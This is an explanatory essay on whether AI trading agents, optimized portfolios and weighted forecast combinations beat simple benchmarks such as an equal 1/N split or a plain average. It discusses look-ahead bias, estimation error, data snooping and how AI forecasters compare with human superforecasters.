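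The bank's strategists warned that this doesn't prove AI can consistently beat markets, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026). The 0.7-point figure is probably too high because it comes from the best of eight agents, and the top score in a group tends to reflect luck as well as skill. More seriously, the researchers couldn't rule out that the agents had in effect cheated, as Shaw notes in *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried* (2026).

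Language models are trained on years of news and commentary about past markets. If a model is asked to invest as if it were 2008, its training may have included reports of what happened in 2009, even if the prompt contains nothing from after 2008. Wang measured this by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real moves was 0.69. For dates after its training ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

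Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), from Tsinghua University and the AI company StepFun, tried to remove this advantage by hiding share names and dates. In *From Knowing to Doing*, they gave one model only price data on Chinese shares. When it could see the share codes, it justified its purchases with facts that weren't in the data, such as a company's position in the liquor industry. When the codes were hidden, it wrote only about price movements. Ten other models tried to identify the hidden shares and dates, and the best got both right in 1.5% of cases, even with five guesses at the share and some leeway on the date.

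Ten models then traded under these conditions from January 2024 to April 2026. Five beat the index of 300 large Chinese shares, which returned 36.9%. The best, a Qwen model, returned 85.3%, and the worst, Kimi K2.6, lost 24.2%. Klement (2026) points out in *AI cannot pick stocks* that when Zhu and colleagues removed the effects of the general market and of broad styles, such as buying shares that had recently done well, only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive contribution from its choice of individual shares, of 0.2%. Kimi's was −77.8%. The five models that beat the index did so mostly through style bets that happened to pay off.

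Memory doesn't always raise a model's returns. In shorter tests of StepFun's own model, the typical return was −2.1% with names and dates visible and −1.8% with both hidden, although the model's memories did change its reasons for buying.

A backtest can also use future information by mistake if its timing is careless. Wang tested a rule that responds to good news about a company's profits by buying its shares for a day, and to bad news by betting against them. When each headline was matched to that day's closing price, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But many headlines came out after the close, too late to trade at that price. When Wang used the publication times and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

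### Where active managers do well

Active funds are more likely to beat an index when they invest outside large US companies. In the first half of 2026, only 38% of emerging-market funds and 35% of funds holding small companies outside the US trailed S&P's benchmarks. Over ten years, by Morningstar's count, 45% of active bond funds, 45% of active global property funds and 37% of active emerging-market funds survived and beat comparable index funds. Only 5% of active funds that buy large, fast-growing US companies did.

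Fees help predict which funds succeed. Across all categories, 33% of the cheapest fifth of active funds succeeded over ten years, compared with 20% of the most expensive fifth. In emerging markets, the figures were 52% and 27%.

Conventional machine-learning models also did well in the Chinese test. Zhu and colleagues trained eighteen models on share prices up to 2022, and six of the eight in their main results beat the index from 2024 to 2026. The best returned 86.6% and never fell more than 7.4% from a peak, while the Qwen agent fell by as much as 24.5%.

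A few firms have beaten the market for decades. Luck would produce some long records. If 1,000 managers each had an even chance of beating the market every year, about one would do it ten years in a row. But luck can't plausibly explain the record of the Medallion fund, run by Renaissance Technologies, a US firm that trades on statistical patterns. Gregory Zuckerman reports in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) that the fund earned about 66% a year before fees and 39% after them between 1988 and 2018. Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway also beat the S&P 500 by a wide margin over more than half a century. *Buffett's Alpha* (Frazzini, Kabiller and Pedersen, 2018) attributes most of that margin to borrowing cheaply and holding safe, inexpensive, high-quality companies.

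Anyone can buy Berkshire's shares, but few people could have known in 1965 that they should. Renaissance has long kept its Medallion fund closed to outside investors, and it limits the fund's size because larger trades would move prices against it.

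## Why is an equal split between assets so hard to beat?

Markowitz designed his method for dividing savings sensibly among a given list of assets. Someone doing only this doesn't have to outguess other investors or earn back fees, as a fund manager does. The method still often does worse than equal shares, mostly because of the way it turns estimates into portfolio weights.

### How mean-variance optimization works

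Markowitz's method is called mean-variance optimization. It has three inputs:

- μ, the list of expected returns above the riskless rate, one for each asset
- Σ, the covariance matrix, a table with the variance of each asset and the covariance of each pair
- γ, the investor's risk aversion, which sets how much extra return makes up for extra variance.

The investor looks for the weights x that maximize expected return minus a penalty for variance:

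x′μ − (γ/2) x′Σx

Setting the derivative to zero gives x = (1/γ) Σ⁻¹μ. Dividing these weights by their sum turns them into shares that add up to 100%, and γ cancels out:

w = Σ⁻¹μ / (1′Σ⁻¹μ)

If investors knew the assets' true expected returns (μ) and covariance matrix (Σ), mean-variance optimization would give them the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio. But they have to estimate both. For 25 assets, they need 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances, or 350 numbers in all. For 50 assets, they need 1,325.

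Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ is the matrix version of dividing by the variance, so combinations of assets that hardly fluctuate get very large weights. Such a combination is often a bet on one asset against a very similar one. Its true return is usually close to zero, so its estimated return is mostly error.

An example from DeMiguel and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. Two assets both have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99, so the best portfolio is half of each. Now suppose that the investor wrongly estimates the first asset's return at 9%. Because the volatilities are equal, the weights are proportional to

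first asset: 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08
second asset: 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91

These add up to 0.17, so the shares are 635% and −535%. For every $100 of savings, the investor sells $535 of the second asset short and puts $635 into the first.

The formula gives this answer because the difference between the two returns has a volatility of only 2.8%, so a one-point advantage looks like an almost safe profit. But a gap of at least one point would appear by chance in about a quarter of ten-year samples. The resulting portfolio has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.31, compared with 0.40 for the equal split. If the correlation were 0.5, the same error would give shares of 59% and 41% and do little harm.

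Errors in the covariance matrix make this worse. The combinations that look safest tend to be those whose estimated risk is too low, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. On the industry portfolios in DeMiguel and colleagues' 2006 draft, the best weights in hindsight lay between −322% and 145%. The weights estimated from ten years of data at a time ranged from about −3,800,000% to 970,000%. Weights become this extreme when the sum in the formula's denominator happens to be close to zero.

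### Fourteen models on seven data sets

In a 2009 study, DeMiguel and colleagues compared the equal split, which they call 1/N, with 14 models on seven sets of monthly returns. The data covered US sectors and industries, national stock markets, and US portfolios sorted by company size and book value. The models included the plain Markowitz portfolio and many that other researchers had designed to reduce estimation error. The main tests used the same ten-year window and monthly trading as Gelmini and Uberti's.

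The study used three measures: the Sharpe ratio, the certainty equivalent and turnover, which is the share of the portfolio traded each month. No model consistently beat the equal split on any of them. On the S&P sectors, the Markowitz portfolio had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 in hindsight but only 0.08 on new months, while the equal split had 0.19.

Optimization did better when Gelmini and Uberti repeated the study with data up to 2023. The original study's models beat 1/N on the Sharpe ratio in 19 of 72 comparisons at the 10% significance level, up from 5 originally. Chance alone would produce about seven wins. But no model won on every data set, and 12 of the 19 wins came from the two sets of portfolios sorted by size and book value. Gelmini and Uberti think the higher volatility of recent decades helped the optimizers.

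### How much data does the optimizer need?

DeMiguel and colleagues also worked out when the plain Markowitz portfolio should overtake 1/N. In the simplest case, the investor knows the covariances and estimates only the expected returns from M months of data. Let S* be the monthly Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio and S_ew that of the equal split. The value of a portfolio to the investor depends on its squared Sharpe ratio, and each estimated return costs 1/M on that scale. With N assets, the optimizer therefore wins on average only if

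S*² − S_ew² > N/M

For the US stock market, they used Sharpe ratios of 0.15 and 0.12. With 25 assets, M must then exceed 25 / (0.0225 − 0.0144), or about 3,090 months, which is 257 years. With 50 assets, it must exceed about 6,170 months. Having to estimate the covariances as well raises these figures further. The draft gives results for several pairs of Sharpe ratios:

| Best possible monthly Sharpe ratio | Equal split's Sharpe ratio | Months needed, 25 assets | Months needed, 50 assets |
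|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | over 200 | about 600 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | about 1,000 | about 2,000 |
| 0.15 | 0.08 | over 1,600 | over 3,200 |
| 0.15 | 0.12 | over 3,000 | over 6,000 |

The bottom row assumes that the equal split already has 80% of the best possible Sharpe ratio, which leaves the optimizer very little to gain. People often quote it as if it applied to all investing. After reading the replies to the study, Collins decided to stop telling audiences that optimization needs 500 years of data (*The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*).

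Collins describes a 2010 reply from Kritzman, Page and Turkington, who objected that nobody would seriously use the average of the past five or ten years as a forecast. In February 2009, for instance, the S&P 500's return over the previous sixty months was −5.66%, while a major bond index had returned about 3%. An optimizer with those inputs would treat shares as both riskier and less rewarding than bonds. Kritzman and colleagues found that optimized portfolios beat the equal split if investors used longer records or just plausible assumptions.

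Gelmini and Uberti's test with a growing window partly supports this. The plain Markowitz portfolio had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N on three of six data sets with the growing window, and on one with a fixed ten-year window.

### Why equal shares can be nearly optimal

The equal split also does well because, in some markets, it is close to the best portfolio. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, explain this with a model in which one common factor, such as the overall stock market, drives all returns:

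return of asset i = βᵢ × factor + noise of asset i

An equal split earns the average β times the factor, plus the average of the noise terms. If the noise terms are independent, their average shrinks as the number of assets grows. For example, with 100 assets that each have a noise volatility of 8%, the equal split's noise volatility is 0.8%. The equal split's return is then almost a constant multiple of the factor's. Multiplying a portfolio by a constant doesn't change its Sharpe ratio, so the equal split does nearly as well as the factor, which is the best portfolio in this model.

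Yuan and Zhou simulated such markets where the highest possible yearly Sharpe ratio was 0.5. The equal split reached 0.41 with 5 assets, 0.475 with 25 and 0.497 with 100.

The Markowitz portfolio gets worse as assets are added, unless the data grow too. Yuan and Zhou give a formula for the share of the best Sharpe ratio that it reaches when there are many assets:

share = √[(1 − η) / (1 + η/S*²)], where η = N/M

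If the best possible yearly Sharpe ratio is 0.5, an optimizer with ten years of data reaches about 27% of it with 25 assets and 17% with 50. If the equal split reaches 85% of the best ratio, the optimizer needs 3,205 months of data to overtake it with 25 assets, which is close to DeMiguel and colleagues' figure. If the equal split reaches only half of the best ratio, the same formula gives about 430 months.

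Real markets have more than one factor. When Yuan and Zhou sorted the S&P 500 shares into groups by company size, the best portfolio in hindsight had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.97 with 10 groups and 1.63 with 100, compared with about 0.55 for an equal split of the index's shares. Much of this gap comes from overfitting. Over the 778 months of data, even if no portfolio had a true ratio above 0.55, the best one in hindsight would have a measured ratio of about 0.7 with 10 groups and 1.5 with 100. A better portfolio than the equal split probably exists, but its true advantage is smaller than the gap measured in hindsight.

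### Constraints, shrinkage and mixtures

Banning short selling is the simplest of several ways researchers have found to limit the damage from bad estimates. In the two-asset example, the investor would then put everything into the first asset, which has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.400, compared with 0.401 for the equal split. DeMiguel and colleagues show that the ban has the same effect as raising the estimated return of each asset the formula would otherwise sell short, so it is a form of shrinkage.

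Shrinking the return estimates directly may not be enough. If the investor in the example moves both estimates halfway towards their average, to 8.75% and 8.25%, the shares are still 343% and −243%. To eliminate the short position, the investor would have to shrink the original gap between the estimates by more than 90%. This helps explain why a standard shrinkage method, the Bayes-Stein portfolio, did only slightly better than the plain Markowitz portfolio in the draft's tests.

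Models that minimized variance and ignored expected returns did better, especially with limits on the weights. In the draft, the model with the highest-ranked out-of-sample Sharpe ratios minimized variance but gave every asset at least half the weight it would have in an equal split.

Investors can also mix an optimized portfolio with the equal split. The mixture dilutes the errors in the optimized weights but keeps some of the information in them. Yuan and Zhou derived the proportions that maximize the Sharpe ratio and tested them on US shares grouped by company size. They used 30 years of data to set the weights and tested the portfolios from 2003 to 2022, with these yearly Sharpe ratios:

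| Number of groups | Equal split | Minimum variance | Minimum variance mixed with equal split | Markowitz | Markowitz mixed with equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.66 |

Every alternative beat the equal split with up to 20 groups, but none did with 100. Mixing restored much of the Markowitz portfolio's performance with 50 and 100 groups but made it worse with 5 and 10. Yuan and Zhou add that the mixtures needed windows of at least 30 years to do this well.

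With more assets than months of data, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so the plain formula doesn't work. For this case, Yuan and Zhou suggest bringing in other information. They combined an equal split of all US shares priced above $5 with the best of 151 *anomalies*, which are trading patterns that have earned more than standard theory predicts. This raised the yearly Sharpe ratio for 1983 to 2021 from 0.73 to 1.97. They warn that anomalies tend to weaken over time. Hindsight is also a problem, because researchers discovered many of these patterns in data from the same decades.

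### Data snooping

*Data snooping* means trying many strategies on the same data and judging the winner as if it had been the only one. If 2,000 strategies are all as good as the equal split, about 100 of them will appear to beat it in a test at the 5% level.

Halbert White's Reality Check corrects for this by testing the winner against the whole set of strategies it came from. It works roughly as follows:

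1. Measure how far each strategy beat the benchmark, and note the largest lead.
2. Redraw the historical periods at random many times, after adjusting the results so that no strategy has a real advantage. Record the largest lead each time.
3. Count how often luck alone produces a lead as large as the real one.

Sullivan, Timmermann and White, in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, applied this correction to trading rules on 100 years of daily Dow Jones data. They started with 26 rules from an earlier study and added many others. Neuhierl and Schlusche, in *Data snooping and market-timing rule performance*, later applied it to rules for moving in and out of the market. Some of these market-timing rules significantly beat buying and holding when tested one at a time, but the advantage generally disappeared after the correction.

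*Asset allocation strategies, data snooping, and the 1 / N rule* (Hsu, Han and colleagues, 2018) compared 16 basic strategies, 126 learning strategies and nearly 2,000 extended ones with the equal split. Some beat it in conventional tests, but few or none did after a correction for the number of strategies tried. Correcting for 2,000 attempts also makes it harder for a slightly better strategy to pass, so this doesn't prove that all the strategies were useless.

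Li found a similar problem in the choice of data sets. He took 13 strategies whose creators had reported that they beat 1/N and tested them on 6,000 data sets sampled from US shares. None beat it consistently, and none beat it significantly in more than 10% of the data sets. Across all the data sets combined, most of the 13 did significantly worse than the equal split.

### The M6 contest

A live contest prevents this kind of snooping. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes one that ran from March 2022 to early 2023. Teams competed for $300,000 in prizes by investing in 50 US shares and 50 exchange-traded funds over twelve four-week rounds. Before each round, they submitted portfolio weights and, for each asset, the probability that its return would rank in each fifth of the 100 assets.

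The investment benchmark was an equal split among all 100 assets. The forecasting benchmark gave every asset a 20% chance of landing in each fifth. Of the 163 teams that entered at the start, 47 (28.8%) beat the investment benchmark over the year, 38 (23.3%) beat the forecasting benchmark and 11 (6.7%) beat both. No team beat the investment benchmark in all twelve rounds.

The contest scored investments by dividing total return by the standard deviation of daily returns. The equal split scored 0.453. The 148 teams that didn't copy it averaged −3.421, with a standard deviation of 9.8.

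These results are only weak evidence against the teams' methods. Many teams lost interest, and 39 of the 163 submitted one portfolio at the start and never changed it. Only 26 sent a new one for every round. One year is also too short to separate skill from luck. In *M6 Investment Challenge*, Staněk (2024) tested whether all the teams and the benchmark could have had the same expected Sharpe ratio, and found the data compatible with this (p = 0.926). The contest therefore gives no good evidence that the best teams were skilled, or that the typical team's method was worse than an equal split.

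The prizes may have distorted the teams' choices too. Staněk showed by simulation that a team with no ability to predict returns could improve its chance of coming first by adjusting its short positions according to its current rank. A trailing team is more likely to win if its portfolio differs from the leader's, even if this doesn't improve its expected return.

*Single-stage portfolio optimization with automated machine learning for M6* (Huang, Newton and colleagues, 2025) reported much better results on the same data after the contest. Its method chooses the weights directly from past data, without separately estimating returns and covariances, and uses a penalty to limit overfitting. The method returned 9.5% and scored 5.045.

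This is weaker evidence than a result from the contest itself. Even if a method uses only past data in each round, its designers already know how the year turned out, and this can influence which methods they try and which results they publish. The score also looks more impressive than it is because it divides a yearly return by a daily standard deviation. On the usual yearly scale, 5.045 is a Sharpe ratio of about 0.3 and the benchmark's 0.453 is about 0.03. A Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1, so the difference could easily be luck.

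### When each side wins

Whether optimization beats an equal split depends on the number of assets, how similar they are and how many years of data are available, and these factors interact. DeMiguel and colleagues' draft shows this in simulations of a market with one common factor. With 10 assets and a realistic noise volatility of 20% a year, the Markowitz portfolio did worse than the equal split with 10 or 30 years of data and better with 500. When they raised the noise to 75%, the assets had much less in common and the equal split became a poor portfolio. The Markowitz portfolio then did better with 30 years of data. At the same noise level, it still did worse with 25 assets and 30 years of data, and with 50 assets it did worse even with 500 years.

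An equal split is harder to beat when the assets are similar, because choosing between them offers less gain and their high correlations magnify errors in the estimates. Likewise, forecasters who weight similar forecasts by their past accuracy often do worse than a plain average.

Platanakis, Sutcliffe and Ye (2020), in *Horses for Courses*, found that the better method depends on the stage of the decision. Large investors usually divide their money among asset classes first and then choose shares within each class. Mean-variance optimization did better in the first stage, which typically involves a few different assets, and an equal split (1/N) did better in the second, which involves many similar ones. Optimizing across classes and splitting equally within them beat the other combinations for US, British, Japanese and international shares.

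An investor who splits equally must also decide what counts as an asset. Collins gives the example of an investor with two bonds and three shares. Splitting equally among all five puts 60% into shares, while splitting equally between bonds and shares puts 50% into shares. Markowitz chose the 50–50 split for his own retirement savings. He said he wanted to avoid regret whether the stock market rose or fell, and didn't cite estimation error as a reason.

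## Why do plain averages of forecasts beat weighted ones?

A central bank that asks fifty economists to forecast next year's inflation can combine their answers with a plain average, or it can give more weight to the economists who have been right more often. Weighting uses more information, but the result is often less accurate.

Combining forecasts is mathematically similar to building a portfolio, with forecast errors in place of returns. It is simpler if all the forecasts are right on average, because the best weights then depend only on the variances and correlations of the errors, and there is no equivalent of expected returns to estimate.

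### The best weights for two forecasts

John Bates and Clive Granger worked out these weights in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969). Suppose two forecasts have error variances σ₁² and σ₂², and their errors have a correlation of ρ. A combined forecast with weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second has an error variance of

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

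w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / D, where D = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

Let w* be the weight on one of two forecasts that minimizes the error variance of their weighted average. Using a different weight w adds (w − w*)² × D to that variance, where D is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Because w − w* is squared, a slightly wrong weight adds very little.

For example, suppose the first forecast has a typical error of 1 point, the second has a typical error of 1.2 points, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The best weight on the first is 0.84/1.24, or 68%. The combined error variance is then 0.871, compared with 0.910 for equal weights. The second forecast's error variance is 44% larger than the first's, but perfect weights reduce the combined error variance by only 4% compared with the plain average.

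| Typical error of the worse forecast (better one = 1) | Correlation of errors | Best weight on the better forecast | Reduction in error variance from the best weights | Past forecasts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 59% | 1.2% | about 80 |
| 1.1 | 0.8 | 73% | 2.5% | about 40 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 68% | 4.3% | just over 20 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 86% | 18.8% | fewer than 10 |

The last column takes into account that forecasters have to estimate the weight from past errors. Estimating it from T past forecasts raises the error variance by a fraction of roughly 1/T. In the top row, someone combining quarterly forecasts would need about twenty years of them before the estimated weight did better than equal weights. In the bottom row, weighting is clearly worthwhile, and even the better forecast alone beats the plain average.

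The formula also gives the less accurate forecast a negative weight when the correlation is higher than the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger one. With typical errors of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.9, the weights are 129% and −29%. The negative weight resembles a short position in an optimized portfolio, and it is just as sensitive to small errors in the estimates.

### The forecast combination puzzle

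In 2004, James Stock and Mark Watson compared many ways of combining forecasts of output growth in seven countries and found that the simplest were the most accurate and the most stable. They called this the *forecast combination puzzle*. The result is puzzling because the weights can be estimated with an ordinary regression, which usually works well with so few unknowns.

The standard explanation, from Smith and Wallis's *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2009), is sampling error in the weights. If the forecasts are about equally good, the best weights are nearly equal, and estimating them mostly adds noise. Smith and Wallis support the common advice to ignore the correlations and weight each forecast by the inverse of its error variance. In the example above, this puts 59% on the better forecast instead of 68%. If the variances were known exactly, this would raise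 the error variance by about 1%, but the weights always lie between 0 and 1 and vary much less from sample to sample.

Most earlier theory derived the best weights as if they were fixed numbers and only then replaced them with estimates. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) treated the weights as random from the start and found that this can add both bias and variance to the combined forecast. With two forecasts, the bias equals the covariance between the first forecast's weight and the gap between the forecasts. If the first forecast tends to get extra weight when it is the higher of the two, the combination will be too high on average, even though neither forecast is biased. When the weights are independent of the forecasts, the extra variance equals the variance of the weight times the average squared gap between the forecasts.

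With two forecasts, equal weights add (½ − w*)² × D to the mean squared error, where w* is the best weight on the first forecast and D is the mean squared difference between the forecasts. An unbiased estimated weight adds its own variance times D. The plain average is therefore more accurate if the estimated weight typically misses the best weight by more than the best weight differs from one half.

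Claeskens and colleagues checked the theory with a million simulated series for each setting, using thirty observations to estimate the weight. When the two forecasts were equally good, the estimated best weights had an error variance 3–4% higher than equal weights, close to the 1/30 from the rough formula. Ignoring the correlation reduced this increase to about 1% or less. When one forecast had less than half the error variance of the other, the estimated weights beat equal weights by 16%, or by 14% if the correlation was ignored. The bias was negligible throughout, so almost all the harm came from the extra variance.

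### How much could better weights gain?

Sampling error can explain the puzzle only if the best weights would improve little on a plain average. Elliott and Liao's *Combining Forecasts* (2025) therefore examines how large that improvement could be. With m forecasts and T past observations, estimating the weights increases the error variance by a fraction of about (m − 1)/T. For seven forecasters and 25 years of quarterly data, that is 6%.

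Elliott and Liao drew random sets of correlations between equally accurate forecasters, allowing no negative correlations or negative optimal weights. In most cases, the optimal weights improved on the plain average by less than 5%. With seven forecasters, estimating the weights added more error than the optimal weights would have removed in nearly all cases with 100 observations and in 90% of cases with 200.

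Elliott and Liao based these assumptions partly on US economists' forecasts of real GDP from 1968 to 2019. The economists had similar error variances, and every pair had positively correlated errors. Elliott and Liao then compared the two methods on all 6,648 groups of three economists with more than forty forecast periods in common. Estimated weights always beat the plain average on the data used to fit them, but out of sample the plain average did better in about half the groups. The groups overlap heavily, so they don't amount to thousands of separate tests.

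Weighting can do much better than a plain average when many forecasts are redundant. For example, if six forecasters copy the average of two independent ones and all add the same mistake, the plain average counts that mistake six times. The best weights are 50% for each of the two independent forecasters and zero for the copiers. Elliott and Liao proved that, under their assumptions, the worst case for the plain average always has this form, so the best response is to drop some forecasts and average the rest.

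They turned this into a method that tries the average of every subset and keeps the one with the smallest past error. In simulations with eight forecasts and 100 past observations, the methods had these mean squared errors:

| Correlations between the eight forecasts | Perfect weights | Plain average | Estimated weights | Average of the best past subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only two forecasts worth keeping | 1.500 | 1.735 | 1.614 | 1.530 |
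| Seven worth keeping | 1.143 | 1.156 | 1.230 | 1.214 |
| Drawn at random | 1.385 | 1.407 | 1.490 | 1.448 |

Choosing a subset beat estimating the weights in all three rows, but it beat the plain average only when most of the forecasts were redundant. The assumption that the best weights are never negative also matters. When Elliott and Liao dropped it, estimated weights beat the plain average of seven forecasts, 1.398 to 1.469. The survey data support this assumption less directly than their assumptions about variances and correlations.

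### Economists' forecasts for the euro area

The European Central Bank has surveyed professional forecasters every quarter since 1999. *Combining expert forecasts* (Genre, Kenny and colleagues, 2013) used the survey to test the plain average against many alternatives: leaving out extreme forecasts, weighting by past performance, estimating the best weights by regression, shrinking those weights, and extracting the common movements in the forecasts. Each combination used only data from before the period it forecast.

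Few of the alternatives beat the plain average for GDP growth or unemployment, but more did for inflation. After applying White's Reality Check to allow for the number of methods tried, Genre and colleagues cautioned against assuming that any of the improvements would last. In an earlier version, *Combining the forecasts in the ECB survey of professional forecasters* (2010), however, Kenny, Genre and colleagues found the improvement for inflation significant even after a correction for data snooping.

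Regression weights are hard to estimate well from the survey because it has several dozen forecasters but ten years of quarterly rounds provide only forty observations. Even so, Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012), in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, found that optimized weights worked well there if they had to be positive and add up to one. Like the ban on short selling in portfolios, this constraint acts as a form of shrinkage.

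Plain averages can also beat weighted ones when there is more data. *Forecast combination puzzle in the HAR model* looks at a standard method that forecasts the Dow Jones index's volatility by combining the previous day's volatility with the averages for the past week and month. Replacing the regression weights with equal ones greatly improved accuracy at every forecast horizon. Sampling error is a less convincing explanation here, because the method has only three predictors and uses daily data. Other possible explanations are that the best weights change over time or that a few days of extreme volatility distort the regression.

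### The M contests

Spyros Makridakis's first forecasting competition, M1, compared 24 methods on 1,001 series of business and economic data in 1982. Complex methods were no more accurate on the whole than simple ones such as exponential smoothing, which forecasts from an average of past values weighted toward recent ones. *Averages of Forecasts* found that averaging more methods improved accuracy and made the choice of methods matter less.

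M2, a smaller contest run in real time, had similar results. In M3, which Makridakis and Michèle Hibon reported in 2000, a simple method called Theta was the most accurate of 24 methods tested on 3,003 series. Rob Hyndman and Baki Billah later showed that Theta amounts to exponential smoothing with a constant trend added.

The M4 forecasting competition, held in 2018, used 100,000 time series. Its main benchmark was a plain average of three kinds of exponential smoothing. Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, and his errors were about 9% smaller than the benchmark's. All six entries that used only machine learning did worse than the benchmark. The runner-up used machine learning to choose weights for nine standard methods according to the features of each series. This weighting beat the plain average because the model could learn from tens of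 thousands of series how well each method suits each kind of data.

Machine learning won the 2020 M5 competition outright. Teams had to forecast Walmart's daily sales across 42,840 series for individual products, stores and larger groupings. The winning entry used decision-tree models and had an error 22% lower than the best benchmark, but it still took the plain average of six forecasts for each product. Only 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat that benchmark, which was again a form of exponential smoothing.

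The early contests mostly used short, unrelated series, and each method fitted one series at a time. A yearly series with a few dozen values is too short to train a neural network. The best M4 and M5 entries learned from many series together, which reduced estimation error. The Walmart products in M5 also had much in common, and the data included prices and holidays, which plain smoothing ignores. More data doesn't help as much when there is little to predict. In M6, which used asset returns, fewer than a quarter of the teams beat a forecast that gave every outcome an equal chance.

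### Averaging people's judgments

Forecasters also give probabilities for single events, such as a ceasefire holding until June. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Weighting forecasters by track record has worked better in a tournament on world events than in economic surveys. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran the tournament from 2011 to 2015 with thousands of volunteers. Many questions had answers within months, so organizers soon had a long record for each person. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared prediction markets with polls there, using more than 2,400 people and 261 questions. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the polls. But polls of people working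 in teams beat the markets when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then adjusted the resulting probabilities. The comparison measured the combined effect of these changes, so we can't tell from it how much the track records alone contributed.

The last adjustment mostly meant *extremizing*, or pushing an average towards 0 or 1. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each sees a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the pieces of evidence are independent, together they justify odds of 49 to 9, or 84%. The plain average is still 70%. A common correction is

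extremized probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 2, 70% becomes 84%. If both people had seen the same evidence, 70% would be right and a should be 1. Jonathan Baron and colleagues (2014) gave a second reason for extremizing. Someone who ought to say 98% can err by many points downwards but only by two upwards, so random errors pull averages towards the middle.

The right value of a depends on how much information the forecasters share, and researchers have to estimate it from past questions. Extremizing to 84% when 70% is right adds about 0.021 to the expected Brier score, as does staying at 70% when 84% is right. Extremizing also makes the forecast worse if the forecasters are already overconfident. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which leading language models were overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, and mostly did worse than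 forecasting the base rate.

A related method, Platt scaling, fits both a multiplier and a shift to the log-odds, so it can move forecasts in either direction. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews an earlier AI system whose Brier score on 177 questions improved from 0.0999 to 0.0934 after Platt scaling, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. But its developers hadn't applied the same method to the crowd's forecasts, and the result didn't hold up on a different set of questions.

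### AI forecasters against human averages

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human ones. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The score is based on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to the actual outcome, and zero means a draw. A score of −20 on a yes-or-no question means the bots gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

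Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still took the top four places, though bots took four of the top ten.

Large teams of bots, with their forecasts averaged, did worse than small ones. In summer, the median team of ten scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Metaculus found a similar pattern in spring. The top bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did progressively worse up to about fifty bots. This fits Elliott and Liao's advice to drop some forecasts and average the rest. Metaculus chose the teams using one set of questions and scored them on another, so the small teams' advantage isn't just the result of picking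 bots that had been lucky.

A second comparison comes from ForecastBench, a Forecasting Research Institute test that uses the median forecast of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), published by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, reports that in spring 2026 superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.039 on questions from prediction platforms, compared with 0.059 for the best AI (lower is better). By July, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecaster median on those questions, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Across all questions, systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with that median. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to adjust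 for the different questions that newer systems answer.

Most of the top systems add search tools and several rounds of analysis to a language model. In May 2026, models without these additions performed close to the Metaculus crowd but well below the professionals, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) put general-purpose models only about six months behind the specialized systems.

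A market price is harder for language models to match than the average forecast of human volunteers. An earlier study found that the combined forecast of twelve models was about as accurate as a crowd of volunteers on 31 tournament questions. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average of its models had roughly twice the Brier score of a prediction market (lower is better), even when the forecasts were matched in time. The volunteers, much like the models, each gave a forecast at a single point and had little at stake, while traders can respond to each other and earn money by correcting a wrong price.

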